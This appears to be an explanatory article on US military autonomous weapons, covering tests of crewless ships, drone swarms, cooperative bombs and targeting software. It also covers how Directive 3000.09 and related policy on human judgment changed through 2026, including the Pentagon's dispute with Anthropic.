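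The second row also becomes difficult if the ship loses radio contact. The directive then forbids a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform to select new targets, but lets it attack one that an operator has already selected. Suppose an officer selects a submarine, the link fails, and Sea Hunter then loses the submarine for 10 minutes, as in the earlier example of a chase. If the ship next detects a submarine somewhere in the search area, it may attack only if this is the same one. The software would have to judge whether it is, and a mistake that would only delay an unarmed ship could lead an armed one to sink a neutral submarine.

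In October 2026 Hung Cao, the acting Navy secretary, praised Seahawk's deployment and said, "Imagine having more guns out there." He was describing a possibility, and the reports of the deployment don't show that the ship was armed. Blueconomy notes that its designers intended it to carry surveillance sensors and sonar, and no weapons. Ranger, a larger crewless ship, test-fired an SM-6 missile in 2021, and ExecutiveGov reports that unmanned surface vessels linked to the Navy struck targets inside Iran in 2026.

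### Successors and auditors

The Navy has changed its plans for follow-on ships twice in about a year. Until 2025 it intended to buy separate medium and large unmanned ships, but it then merged them into a programme called the Modular Attack Surface Craft, according to a January 2026 Congressional Research Service report. The word "Attack" suggested that the Navy was now planning for weapons from the start. Within months it had cancelled that programme too and announced a "marketplace" in which companies offer finished designs (Defense Daily's *Navy Changes MUSV Plans Again, Cancelling MASC*).

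According to Gassler's Navy testimony to the Senate, officials concluded after years of tests with Sea Hunter and other prototypes that industry's technology was mature enough to buy without more government-funded prototypes. The Navy chose seven companies for sea trials in May 2026. ExecutiveBiz reports a goal of 36 ships by the end of fiscal year 2027, but another article, ExecutiveBiz (2026), describes a shipbuilding plan with three ships that year and 47 in all by fiscal year 2031. Money that Congress approved in 2025 might pay for some of the difference.

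The plan's three ships for 2027 would cost $171 million, or $57 million each. That is nearly three times Littlefield's $20 million target for a ship like Sea Hunter, although the new designs may be larger and carry more equipment.

In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, published a public version of a secret March 2025 report criticising the Navy's management of autonomous systems. GAO warned that without rapid action by senior leaders the Navy risked "not meeting the fleet's urgent needs", according to Navy Times' *US Navy must improve process for developing autonomous systems, watchdog says* (2026). It found that unclear responsibilities were causing inefficiency and confusion, and it wanted the Navy to manage its autonomous systems as one portfolio instead of separately.

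The Navy has since put one executive in charge of buying these systems, which addresses part of the complaint. The published criticism concerns organisation and gives no evidence of how often the ships break down or how well their operators control them. GAO classified the original report as secret and barred its release to foreign nationals.

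## Swarms, cooperating aircraft and targeting software tested from 2014 to 2021

The missile and the submarine hunter were two of many military projects that automated part of targeting. For *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) compiled data on 381 systems from around the world. They found that loitering weapons, such as LOCAAS, were the only type of offensive weapon known to be able to find and attack targets by themselves.

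Six more American projects from this period are relevant alongside LRASM and Sea Hunter. Four used several machines that divided a job among themselves, and two were software that pointed out possible targets to people.

### Patrol boats that share the work

The Office of Naval Research (ONR) tested crewless boats for two weeks in August 2014 on the James River in Virginia. They escorted a Navy ship, and when a simulated enemy vessel appeared, they left to surround it. A kit of sensors and software called CARACaS steered the boats and chose their routes.

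The Office of Naval Research's *The Future Is Now* (2014) reports that "as many as 13" boats operated under either autonomous or remote control. According to Naval Technology, five crewless boats worked together, alongside crewed and remotely controlled ones. Thirteen was therefore the size of the whole fleet, fewer than half of which steered themselves as a team.

ONR said a sailor supervising the mission would have to initiate any weapons fire. Popular Science headlined its report *Navy Demonstrates Swarm Of Armed Robot Boats*, but ONR's account doesn't mention any firing. It also doesn't say who declared the simulated vessel hostile. Even if a sailor controls the firing, software could still choose the vessel and direct the boats to surround it.

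In the second trial, four boats patrolled part of the lower Chesapeake Bay between 6 September and 3 October 2016, according to Inside Defense. When an unknown vessel entered the area, the software chose which boat would approach it. That boat classified the vessel as harmless or suspicious, and others helped to trail it while the rest continued the patrol. The Office of Naval Research's *Autonomous Swarmboats* (2016) says the boats sent status updates to a human supervisor, who did not steer them.

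Of the eight steps of an attack, the boats carried out search, detection, tracking and classification. They also chose which vessel to follow, but nobody was going to shoot at it, so a wrong classification would have done little harm. ONR later examined further missions for the software.

### Dividing tasks without a leader

The simplest way to divide work among vehicles is to have one controller assign it, but then the whole group fails if an enemy destroys the controller or jams its signals. Alternatively, every vehicle can run the same program and exchange a little information with the others. In one common method, an auction, each vehicle calculates how well it could do each job and sends the others its score as a bid.

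ONR doesn't name the method its boats used in its accounts of the trials, so this example is invented. Three boats have three jobs to fill, and each boat calculates its own score out of 100 from its position, speed and fuel.

| | Approach the intruder | Guard the channel | Continue the patrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat A | 90 | 80 | 30 |
| Boat B | 85 | 40 | 35 |
| Boat C | 50 | 45 | 40 |

Each boat first bids for the job it would do best, which for all three is approaching the intruder. A wins with 90. B and C then bid for the channel, and C wins by 45 to 40. B gets the patrol, where it scores 35, bringing the group's total to 170.

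Each boat works out this result for itself from the same bids and the same rule, instead of hearing it from another boat. The rule also has to cover ties. If A sank, B would take the intruder and C the channel without waiting to be told, and the patrol would stop.

The total would be higher, at 205, if B approached the intruder, A guarded the channel and C continued the patrol. The auction doesn't produce this assignment because it gives A the job with the highest single score, although B is nearly as good at that job and A is by far the best at guarding the channel.

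The total score from an auction like this is always at least half of the best possible total, and in this example it is 83%. Each winning bid can block at most two assignments in the best plan, one by using up the boat and one by using up the job. Neither can have a higher score than the winning bid, because that assignment would have won instead.

Lost messages cause a different kind of error. Suppose jamming cuts A off from the other two boats. A still assigns itself the intruder, but B doesn't receive A's message and does the same. C guards the channel, and no boat patrols. This wastes some fuel, but the same error among bombs could lead two to hit one target and none to hit another.

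An auction assigns jobs that have already been chosen. If an officer has listed three ships to attack, the bidding only settles which weapon goes to which ship. But software that adds to the list any ship that looks hostile has selected the targets before the bidding starts.

### The 103 Perdix drones

The Perdix drone weighs 290 grams and can fly for a little over 20 minutes. In October 2016, three F/A-18 fighters released 103 Perdix drones over China Lake, California. The Department of Defense said the drones made decisions collectively, flew in formation and showed "self-healing", meaning the group adjusted when drones joined or left.

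William Roper, who directed the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office, the office behind the test, called the drones "a collective organism, sharing one distributed brain" and said that each drone communicated with every other one. The 103 drones formed 5,253 pairs (103 × 102 / 2), far more than a person could manage, though a single broadcast of a drone's position can reach all the others within range.

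The Strategic Capabilities Office's *Perdix Fact Sheet* makes the drones sound less independent. An operator calls a "play", such as watching a field, and the drones decide how best to carry it out. They can't switch to another play, so even without directing each drone, the operator can predict what the group will do, though not the path any one drone will take.

People therefore chose the drones' task, while the drones set their own flight paths. Their main purpose was surveillance, and neither official account mentions a weapon. In a 2015 exercise in Alaska, they had watched areas of land and sea, once with 20 drones flying together. Roper said humans would always be in the loop, which here could only mean that a person chose the play.

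After the test, the Pentagon looked for companies that could build Perdix in batches of up to 1,000. Air Force Magazine's *Perdix Program Could be DOD’s Pathfinder to Progressive Projects* reports that Roper's office was also designing a seventh generation.

### CODE and the targets that appear late

DARPA's Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) programme developed software for larger drones whose operators might lose contact with them. A drone that lost contact normally went back to its last programmed mission. CODE let a group of drones keep to the commander's objectives and continue dividing the work among themselves.

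In early flights at China Lake, the software controlled the direction, height, speed and sensors of Tigershark drones, according to DARPA. Harder tests followed at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes three weeks of trials with up to six real and 24 simulated drones, in which the group lost communications and GPS for long periods. In the final demonstration, in February 2019, six Tigersharks flew with up to 14 simulated aircraft (DARPA, 2019).

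The drones stood in for strike aircraft, and the testers gave them virtual targets and simulated air defences. A Tigershark has about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft meant to use CODE, and DARPA said it scaled the simulated threats to match. Because the targets were virtual, the trials were better evidence that the software could coordinate a group than that it could recognise a real target.

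A human commander set the objectives and could direct the drones at the start of each mission. After the links failed, the drones had to find and engage both planned targets and "pop-up" targets, which appear after the mission has begun. Nobody could have selected an individual pop-up target beforehand; at most, the commander could have selected a group that turned out to include it.

Hoffman (2018) describes CODE's goal as engaging targets under established rules of engagement, with one human mission commander supervising. That goal is hard to reconcile with a test in which the commander could not reach the drones. Rules written in advance still limit what the drones do, but nobody is checking whether those rules fit what the drones find.

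The 2012 directive bars semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned aircraft from choosing new targets after losing contact with their operators. An armed version of CODE that attacked a pop-up target under jamming would therefore have needed senior review as an autonomous weapon, unless a person had already selected the group the target belonged to. The trials did not need this review because they were early research with simulated attacks.

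DARPA planned to end its part in 2019 and hand CODE to NAVAIR, which would offer the software to the other services.

### Golden Horde's three flights

The Air Force went beyond simulated attacks with its Golden Horde project, which connected real bombs by radio so that they could change targets after release. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) took the Small Diameter Bomb, an unpowered bomb that glides on small wings, and replaced its laser seeker with a radio, a processor and a seeker that homes in on GPS jammers.

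| Date | Bombs | What AFRL reported |
|---|---|---|
| 15 December 2020 | 2 | Detected a jammer and picked two higher-priority targets, but hit a fail-safe location |
| 19 February 2021 | 4 | Identified a pop-up target, assigned themselves to several targets and timed their strikes |
| 25 May 2021 | 6 | Received a new target from a ground station, and two bombs struck one location together |

AFRL blamed the miss in the first test on a mistake in loading the software. The bombs agreed on their targets, but the new positions never reached each bomb's steering system. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in a headline that the bombs fell short, while AFRL's lead investigator was "very pleased" because the radios and shared software had worked. Both judgments are fair, since the test showed that the bombs could agree on targets but not that they could hit them.

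AFRL had fixed the fault by the second test. The third test involved two F-16s, and AFRL (2021) says the test met all three of its objectives. The Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI), which wrote the software that assigned the targets, called the flights "live-fire" tests in *Collaborative Weapons Work Together to Respond to Changing Conditions* (2021). AFRL didn't say in its announcements whether the bombs carried explosives.

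Golden Horde had no lead bomb. Peter Crump of GTRI described the system as "completely decentralized, so everybody kind of does everything". GTRI had written the software for powered drones and had to adapt it because a gliding bomb can't regain lost height. For example, a bomb that travels 8 metres forward for every metre it falls can reach a target 40 kilometres away from a height of 5,000 metres, but only 16 kilometres away from 2,000 metres. The software therefore had to check that a bomb could still reach a new target before redirecting it.

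The tests in this section come closest to what enthusiasts imagined for LRASM. The Golden Horde bombs divided several targets among themselves, while the four LRASMs fired in a 2024 salvo had only one ship to hit.

### What the playbook limited

AFRL used plays too. A play was a way of working together that the bombs could start or stop when certain conditions held, and a mission planner decided which plays to load. The planner also loaded rules of engagement, which listed what the bombs could and could not do. The descriptions from AFRL and GTRI suggest roughly this sequence:

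1. Before take-off, the planner loads the targets, their priorities, the plays and the rules of engagement.
2. After release, the bombs contact each other and share what they detect.
3. The software checks whether the conditions for a play hold, such as the loss of a bomb.
4. The rules of engagement remove any option that the planner has not allowed.
5. The software ranks the remaining targets and assigns bombs that can reach them.
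6. If no acceptable target remains, the bombs do what the planner specified for that case.

Suppose a planner assigns four bombs to three targets. The top priority is a missile launcher, which needs two bombs, while a radar and a fuel depot need one each. An air defence missile then destroys one of the bombs heading for the launcher. Under a play for lost bombs, the bomb meant for the depot is redirected to the launcher if it is still high enough to reach it. The planner ranked the launcher above the depot but didn't choose which bomb would hit the launcher.

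Trimble's *Small Bombs, Jet-Powered Decoys To Demo Semi-Autonomy* also describes the reverse case. If the first of two bombs destroys a target, it or the second bomb can signal the others to attack alternative targets. This avoids wasting bombs, but someone must first define what counts as destroyed, and a burning decoy might meet that definition.

In the first test, the bombs' seekers detected the jammer, and the software checked the preloaded rules and found that it was not the highest-priority target. If a planner had ranked jammers first, the bombs might have attacked it. Whether a person had selected that jammer would then depend on what the planner knew, as with an LRASM order that names only a type of ship.

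AFRL gave two different reasons for calling Golden Horde semi-autonomous. Its fact sheet *Golden Horde Colosseum* says the weapons engage only targets or specific target groups that an operator selected during mission planning. This follows the directive's wording. Elsewhere, AFRL said the weapons were semi-autonomous because they could not depart from an approved list of plays. Janes likewise reports that the system selects only from set plays and can't violate its rules of engagement.

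The second reason is not enough. A list of plays limits how the bombs behave, but it may not limit what they attack. "Attack any radar that switches on in this area" could be an approved play, and a bomb that followed it would still have selected its own target. Whether the label applies therefore depends on which plays the planner loads.

AFRL did not say whether a planner had listed the second test's pop-up target in advance, so that case is unclear. In the third test, the new target came from a ground station outside the group. If a person there chose it, they did so after release, whereas the fact sheet requires a human to select the target during mission planning.

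AFRL had said after the first flight that it did not intend to put the technology into service on this bomb. It cancelled planned tests with air-launched decoys, and it ended work on the bombs after the third flight. It then moved on to the Colosseum, a simulation environment where companies could test cooperating weapons.

### Project Maven's labels

Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work set up Project Maven in April 2017 to apply image recognition to drone video, because the military was recording far more than its analysts could watch. The software marked objects such as vehicles and people, and analysts judged what the objects were. It did part of the detection and classification but did not control any vehicle or weapon, and people still selected targets and handled every later step.

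Officials presented this as relief from tedious work. In 2018, thousands of Google employees objected to their company's part in it, and Google decided not to renew its contract. The employees had a point, because a label on a screen can be an early step towards an attack, even if several people have to act on it first.

The human check also catches false alarms better than missed objects. Suppose the software examines 36,000 images from a ten-hour flight, one per second, and wrongly marks something in one of every thousand. An analyst can review and dismiss those 36 false alarms. But if the software fails to mark a school bus beside a target, the analyst may never look at that image.

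The Pentagon moved most of the project to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and aerial images, in 2023.

### How ATLAS became a "killing machine"

Lieutenant General John Shanahan, who ran Maven before he took over the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, foresaw the next controversy, which was over the Army's Advanced Targeting and Lethality Automated System, or ATLAS. In February 2019 the Army invited companies to a meeting about ATLAS at Fort Belvoir, Virginia. In its notice, the Army asked for "autonomous target acquisition technology" connected to a ground vehicle's fire controls, Defense Daily reported. It wanted vehicles to acquire, identify and engage targets at least three times faster than crews could manually. According to Inside Defense, the Army also wrote that ATLAS would combine sensors, processing and fire control "into a weapon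 system".

The passages that alarmed readers did not specify who would fire. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, pointed out that "LA" in the name stood for "Lethality Automated", and said that acquiring, identifying and engaging targets was essentially the United Nations' definition of lethal autonomy.

Breaking Defense reporter Sydney Freedberg blamed military language in *Fear & Loathing In AI*. The Army uses "lethality" for anything that makes a weapon more effective, including a better sight, and "engage" can mean anything from destroying something to talking to someone. The explanation of "lethality" is convincing. The explanation of "engage" is less so, because in a notice about fire control, engaging a target normally means shooting at it, and Directive 3000.09 uses the word the same way.

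Within hours of the notice appearing, Shanahan contacted the Army to try to prevent the "firestorm" he feared in the press. He was too late, and on 26 February Quartz published an article headlined "The US Army Wants to Turn Tanks Into AI-Powered Killing Machines".

An Army official told Defense One that the Office of the Secretary of Defense then suggested changes to the notice (*US Military Changing ‘Killing Machine’ Robo-tank Program After Controversy*, 2019). The Army also began drafting talking points. Another official said that a machine able to identify and engage targets was not "in a position to kill anybody". BBC's *US seeks to allay fears over killer robots* reported the Defense Department's assurance that humans would always make the final decision on whether armed robots could shoot.

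Quartz's *When is a killer robot tank not a killer robot tank?* printed in full the paragraph that the Army added to the notice. In it, the Army said that autonomous functions in weapons "remain subject to the guidelines" in Directive 3000.09, that the notice did not change Pentagon policy, and that the department would check all uses of machine learning against its legal and ethical standards. Officials speaking to reporters promised that a person would fire, but neither the added paragraph nor the directive includes that promise.

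Gizmodo noted that the Army had left all of the original wording in place. Companies were therefore answering the same request as before.

### What the crew of an ATLAS vehicle would do

In Breaking Defense's *ATLAS* (2019), Army engineers described a less alarming system than the notice had. The software would search the sensors' images and give the crew a list of "objects of interest". A soldier would choose one, the gun would turn towards it, and the gunner would look through the sights before deciding whether to shoot. The crew could add objects to the list, delete them or switch the software off.

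Don Reago, who directed the Army's night vision laboratory, compared ATLAS to a second pair of eyes. He said it might flag a person who seemed to be carrying a weapon, but the soldier would judge whether that person was hostile. The soldier also had to press a palm switch to fire, because the firing pin could not reach the weapon otherwise.

Russell replied that the Army could easily remove the approval step, and Freedberg agreed that a motor could press the switch instead of a hand. Russell also worried about crews who kept the switch but stopped checking, the automation bias seen in Patriot crews. Paul Scharre thought a bright red outline on the display might encourage soldiers to shoot, while a yellow one, together with training that held them responsible for mistakes, would make them more careful.

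The Army's speed goal could shorten the same check. Suppose a crew needs 12 seconds to deal with a target, including 3 for the gunner's final look. To be three times faster, the crew must finish in 4 seconds, so software would have to cut the other 9 seconds to 1 to leave the gunner's 3 unchanged. If the final look originally took more than a third of the total time, the gunner would have to look for less time to meet the goal, however much the other steps were automated.

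ATLAS was still under development in 2020, by which time the Army had renamed it the Advanced Targeting and Lethality Aided System. Breaking Defense (2020) describes a trial at Aberdeen Proving Ground, Maryland, in which 44 soldiers used a touchscreen linked to a 50 mm cannon in an unmanned turret. They fired no live rounds. The software showed close-up pictures of possible targets. When a soldier tapped one, the turret turned towards it and the system chose the ammunition.

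The wording of the new name was a concession to critics, but the work continued in the same direction. A person still chose each target. *Army Test-Drives Advanced Targeting System*, an Army video, says that crews could engage three targets in the time usually needed for one, so the speed goal also remained. The engineers also planned to add software to rank targets by threat.

The more important change was that by 2020 the Army wanted to use software like ATLAS to let one person do the jobs of both commander and gunner. In 2019 Reago had described ATLAS as being like an extra soldier in the tank. In a tank today, the commander picks out a target and the gunner checks it before shooting. If one soldier did both jobs, the software would do the second check.

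Reago also said that in 30 years no senior Army leader had told him they wanted to take people out of the decision. But that October, the Army's acquisitions chief, Bruce Jette, spoke publicly about a turret that could identify threats, select targets and fire without human involvement, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. He suggested adding an interface afterwards for any "safety concerns". His remarks give some support to Russell's concern about the approval step, though they don't show that ATLAS was meant to become such a turret.

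At the time of the Aberdeen trial, the Army planned to fire live ammunition within about a month and then decide what to do with ATLAS.

### Who selected the targets

In this table, selecting a target includes choosing a vessel to intercept, even when nobody planned to shoot at it.

| Who selected the target | System | Largest test | Armed in tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | ATLAS | One turret, 44 soldiers | Had a 50 mm cannon, but no live ammunition by October 2020 |
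| A person set the limits, and software chose within them | Golden Horde | 6 bombs | Real bombs, but AFRL did not say whether the warheads were live |
| A person set the objectives, and software could add pop-up targets | CODE | 6 real drones with up to 24 simulated | No, the attacks were simulated |
| Software, with a person supervising | Patrol boats, 2016 | 4 boats | No weapons reported |
| Not stated | Patrol boats, 2014 | 5 crewless boats in a fleet of up to 13 | No firing reported |
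| Nobody, because the task was surveillance | Perdix | 103 drones | No weapons reported |
| People, after software had labelled objects | Project Maven | Software only | Not a weapon |

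## How the rules on human judgment changed from 2020 to 2026

Project Maven's labelling software was not a weapon, so Directive 3000.09 did not cover it. On 21 February 2020 the defense secretary adopted five ethical principles for all of the Defense Department's artificial intelligence, whether or not it is part of a weapon. The reissued directive, the department's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), repeats them. The last column of this table applies each principle to an anti-ship missile.

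| Principle | What it requires | For a missile that recognises ships |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | People use "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for the AI | An officer answers for the order to attack |
| Equitable | Deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias | The software should not mistake one country's ferries for warships more often than another's |
| Traceable | Staff understand the technology and can audit its data and methods | Engineers can find out why the missile accepted a ship |
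| Reliable | Defined uses, with testing in those uses throughout the system's life | Tests in crowded water if crews will fire it there |
| Governable | The ability to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate the system | A way to break off a mistaken attack |

The last principle is the hardest for a missile to meet. If jamming cuts the data link, nobody can deactivate the missile, so its software would have to detect any mistake. An unmanned ship is easier to govern because it moves slowly and may regain contact before it does harm.

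The principles apply only to AI, and a weapon can select targets without AI. Officials haven't said whether LRASM uses machine learning, so it is unclear how far the principles cover its recognition software.

### What the 2023 directive kept

Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved the new directive on 25 January 2023. The U.S. Department of Defense said in a press release, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, that it made the update because the department and the world had changed, and because of a routine requirement to reissue directives. Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the policy, told Breaking Defense and other reporters that it was "not a major policy change".

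He was largely right. The directive still requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining the phrase, and it still excludes mines, unarmed platforms and cyber operations. An autonomous weapon that isn't exempt still needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, although the officials have changed. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff replaced the chairman. Because the department had split the old acquisition job in two, the research and engineering chief now takes part in the first review and the acquisition chief in the second.

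The new text also drops the word "human" from several phrases, so that "human operator" becomes "operator". The glossary defines an operator as a person, so this change does not appear to allow software to supervise weapons.

### The working group and the flowchart

In 2019 Paul Scharre complained that it was unclear how to start a senior review. The 2023 directive names the office that receives requests, includes a flowchart of the process and creates an Autonomous Weapon System Working Group. The group includes policy officials, engineers, lawyers, testers, AI specialists and officers from the Joint Staff. It can advise a military service on whether a weapon needs senior review and help the service prepare for the review.

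The working group doesn't approve weapons. Horowitz said its job was to "put the paper package together" for the senior officials. The group gives advice only when a service asks for it, so it may never see a weapon that the service is confident is exempt.

Another change partly makes up for this by requiring the acquisition chief to ensure that programmes document, before development and again before fielding, any decision that a weapon is exempt. Labelling LRASM semi-autonomous was such a decision. For a new version of the missile, the record would let an inspector see who made the decision and why, but the department does not have to publish it.

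The directive's rules lead through four questions:

1. Does the directive cover the weapon at all?
2. Is the weapon autonomous, or does it have any mode in which it is intended to be?
3. If so, does its intended use fall under one of the exemptions?
4. If it isn't exempt, does an earlier approval already cover it?

This process ends at the second question for LRASM because officials class the missile as semi-autonomous. For an unmanned ship, it ends at the first question while the ship is unarmed, but it could continue to the fourth once the ship carries a weapon.

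### How the exemptions changed

The exemptions changed more than Horowitz's description suggests, especially for unmanned ships.

| Weapon and use | 2012 directive | 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| LRASM attacking a destroyer that an officer has chosen | Ordinary approval | Ordinary approval |
| LRASM with a setting for attacking any destroyer of a class in an area | Unclear | Senior review |
| Unmanned ship firing a torpedo at a submarine that an operator has chosen | Ordinary approval | Ordinary approval |
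| Unmanned ship designed to choose a new submarine if its link fails | Senior review | Senior review |
| Supervised automatic gun defending a deployed unmanned ship from missiles | Senior review | Ordinary approval |

The second row changed for two reasons. The new text makes clear that a class of ship is not a "specific target group". It also exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from senior review only if the weapon has no mode in which it is intended to act autonomously. If the Navy added such a mode to LRASM, the missile would need senior review even if crews nearly always fired it at named ships.

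This rule about modes also replaces an older safeguard. The 2012 directive barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from selecting new targets after losing contact with their operators. The 2023 version omits that ban, but a ship designed to choose a new submarine whenever its link failed would have an autonomous mode, so it would still need review. The new rule also applies to missiles launched from crewed aircraft, which the old ban did not mention.

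The 2023 text loosened the rules for the automatic gun in the last row. The old exemption for defensive weapons covered only crewed ships and bases. A new exemption covers supervised weapons that defend deployed unmanned vehicles and vessels. Unlike the exemption for weapons defending crewed ships, it is not limited to intercepting time-critical or saturation attacks, so as worded it might cover a gun that fires at a small boat coming too close.

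The gun may be exempt even though the boat would have people in it. The 2012 directive said that exempt defensive weapons could not select "humans as targets", while the 2023 text says that they select "materiel targets", which means equipment. This matches how officials had already treated Patriot, whose automatic mode can fire at a crewed aircraft. If the gun is exempt, three senior officials would not have to examine it first, but the laws of war and the rules of engagement would still apply.

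The new exemption also depends on someone being able to stop the gun, which nobody can do if an enemy jams the link to a ship alone at sea. Designers could make the gun switch off when the link fails, but then an enemy could disable it by jamming the link before attacking. If the gun stayed on, it would operate without the supervision that the exemption requires.

### Testing and acceptable risk

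The 2012 directive required a weapon to stop or get further instructions if it could not finish an engagement within the intended time. The 2023 text applies the same requirement to the intended area. For LRASM, this means the missile should not follow a ship out of the area the commander intended, such as into a neutral country's waters. The missile can stay within that area only if it can determine its own position, which is harder when an enemy jams GPS.

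Weapons that use AI must also pass tests showing that engineers can quickly reprogram their algorithms with new data. This would be useful for a missile whose library lacks a new class of warship. Because a quick correction can introduce new errors, the directive still requires tests after software changes.

The directive defines minimising failures as reducing the risk of unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this doesn't mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. LRASM's designers may therefore accept some chance of hitting a neutral ship to miss fewer targets, but the directive doesn't set a maximum for that chance.

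The 2023 text kept the waiver but loosened its terms. Under the 2012 text, the deputy secretary could waive everything in the senior review except the legal review. The 2023 text drops that exception, although another part of the directive still requires the services to have lawyers review each weapon.

### Silence about the reviews

In 2019 the Pentagon said that no weapon had needed senior review. After the 2023 update, it stopped saying whether any had. In September 2023 a spokesperson wrote that the department could not comment on the review of "any particular weapon system", according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*. Asked again whether officials had assessed any autonomous weapons, the spokesperson had nothing to add and gave no reason for not answering.

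At a conference in August 2023, a senior official said the department had started the process but suggested that the details were classified. This could mean that a weapon was under senior review, or only that the working group had begun advising programmes.

Secrecy about one weapon's software is easy to justify because an enemy could use the details to deceive the weapon. It is less clear how an enemy would benefit from knowing only the number of reviews, which the department had disclosed when the number was zero. The department's later silence is weak evidence that the number had changed, since officials may have adopted a stricter disclosure rule.

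Congress has since required more disclosure, mainly to Congress. The defense act for fiscal year 2025 requires reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* adds legal reviews to those reports. It also requires the defense secretary to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any waiver under Directive 3000.09. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last.

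The notice must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex. It is due after the waiver, so the military could already be using the weapon when the committees hear of the waiver. The rule covers any successor to the directive, so the Pentagon cannot avoid it by reissuing the policy under another number. But if a new directive abolished the senior review, or exempted more weapons from it, there would be fewer waivers to report.

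Congress wouldn't learn anything about LRASM from the notice rule while officials class the missile as semi-autonomous, because an exempt missile doesn't need a waiver. The rule could matter a great deal for an armed unmanned ship. If the Navy wanted to send one to war quickly with software that chose which submarines to attack, it would need either the senior review or a waiver, and Congress would learn of a waiver within a month.

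### The dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the argument shifted from the Pentagon's own rules to a supplier's. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first of the leading AI developers to put its models on the government's classified networks. It refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful use".

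That demand conflicted with Anthropic's position because American policy doesn't prohibit fully autonomous weapons. Using a weapon that passed senior review and complied with the laws of war would be lawful, so Anthropic wanted a limit that the directive does not contain. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that the most advanced AI was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, he accepted that the military should make operational decisions and said the company's exceptions concerned only "high-level usage areas".

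President Donald Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 27 February that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared Claude, Anthropic's AI model, a supply chain risk. The Defense Department's chief information officer then gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

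Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts under two laws, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains why the results differed. On 27 August, a federal court in California ruled for Anthropic because the law in that case defines a supply chain risk as sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", which does not include enforcing a contract in good faith. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The law in that case covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product's design or operation, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation.

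The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions". According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), they said the definition depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now use the label against any contractor that enforced a restriction the government disliked, even a lawful one applied in good faith.

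On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

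The two rulings concern purchasing law. Neither settles whether an autonomous weapon would be lawful or how much human judgment it would require. They have even less bearing on LRASM, which the Pentagon doesn't class as autonomous and which no public evidence connects with Claude. They could matter more for an unmanned ship. A company might write a ship's control software so that it can't release a torpedo without a person's approval, and the Navy might want to remove that step. If the law covered the software, the Pentagon might be able to use the majority's reasoning to treat the restriction as a supply chain risk. Any requirement for human approval would then have to come from the government's own rules.

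### AI that initiates an attack

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, the official guide to how the armed forces decide what to attack, but did not publish the new version. Bloomberg News reviewed a copy. According to its report, carried by NDTV, a new chapter on the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and contrasts them with current systems, in which a person initiates actions. The doctrine says that the speed of war and rivals' advances "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

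A Pentagon official responded that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its "AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets." The official was describing the present, while the earlier statement was about a possible future, so the two don't directly contradict each other.

The official's statement about the present is hard to reconcile with older weapons, because Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot can all select and fire at targets automatically. The statement is true only if their software doesn't count as AI, or if switching on the automatic mode is the critical decision. It also goes further than the policy, which still does not require a human in the loop.

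The doctrine also warns the military not to rely too heavily on AI output without human oversight. It says that depending on AI alone raises "serious moral and legal dilemmas" that require clear ethical guidelines, but it does not supply them. It keeps commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their areas. Some targeting specialists told Bloomberg that more automation could prevent mistakes, for example by checking a target against public maps and flagging anything odd for a person to examine. Software used this way would not choose what to attack.

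Human monitoring would differ between the missile and the ship. An aircrew could monitor LRASM only if its data link still worked late in its flight, and would have only seconds to judge a clear infrared image. An armed Sea Hunter might follow a submarine for days, so a supervisor would have plenty of time to examine the evidence, but people do badly at long, dull watches. The doctrine doesn't change the approval either weapon needs, because that depends on Directive 3000.09.

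### The order to rewrite the directive

Trump ordered a new version of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and required yearly reviews after that. As of 3 December 2026, no updated text was public.

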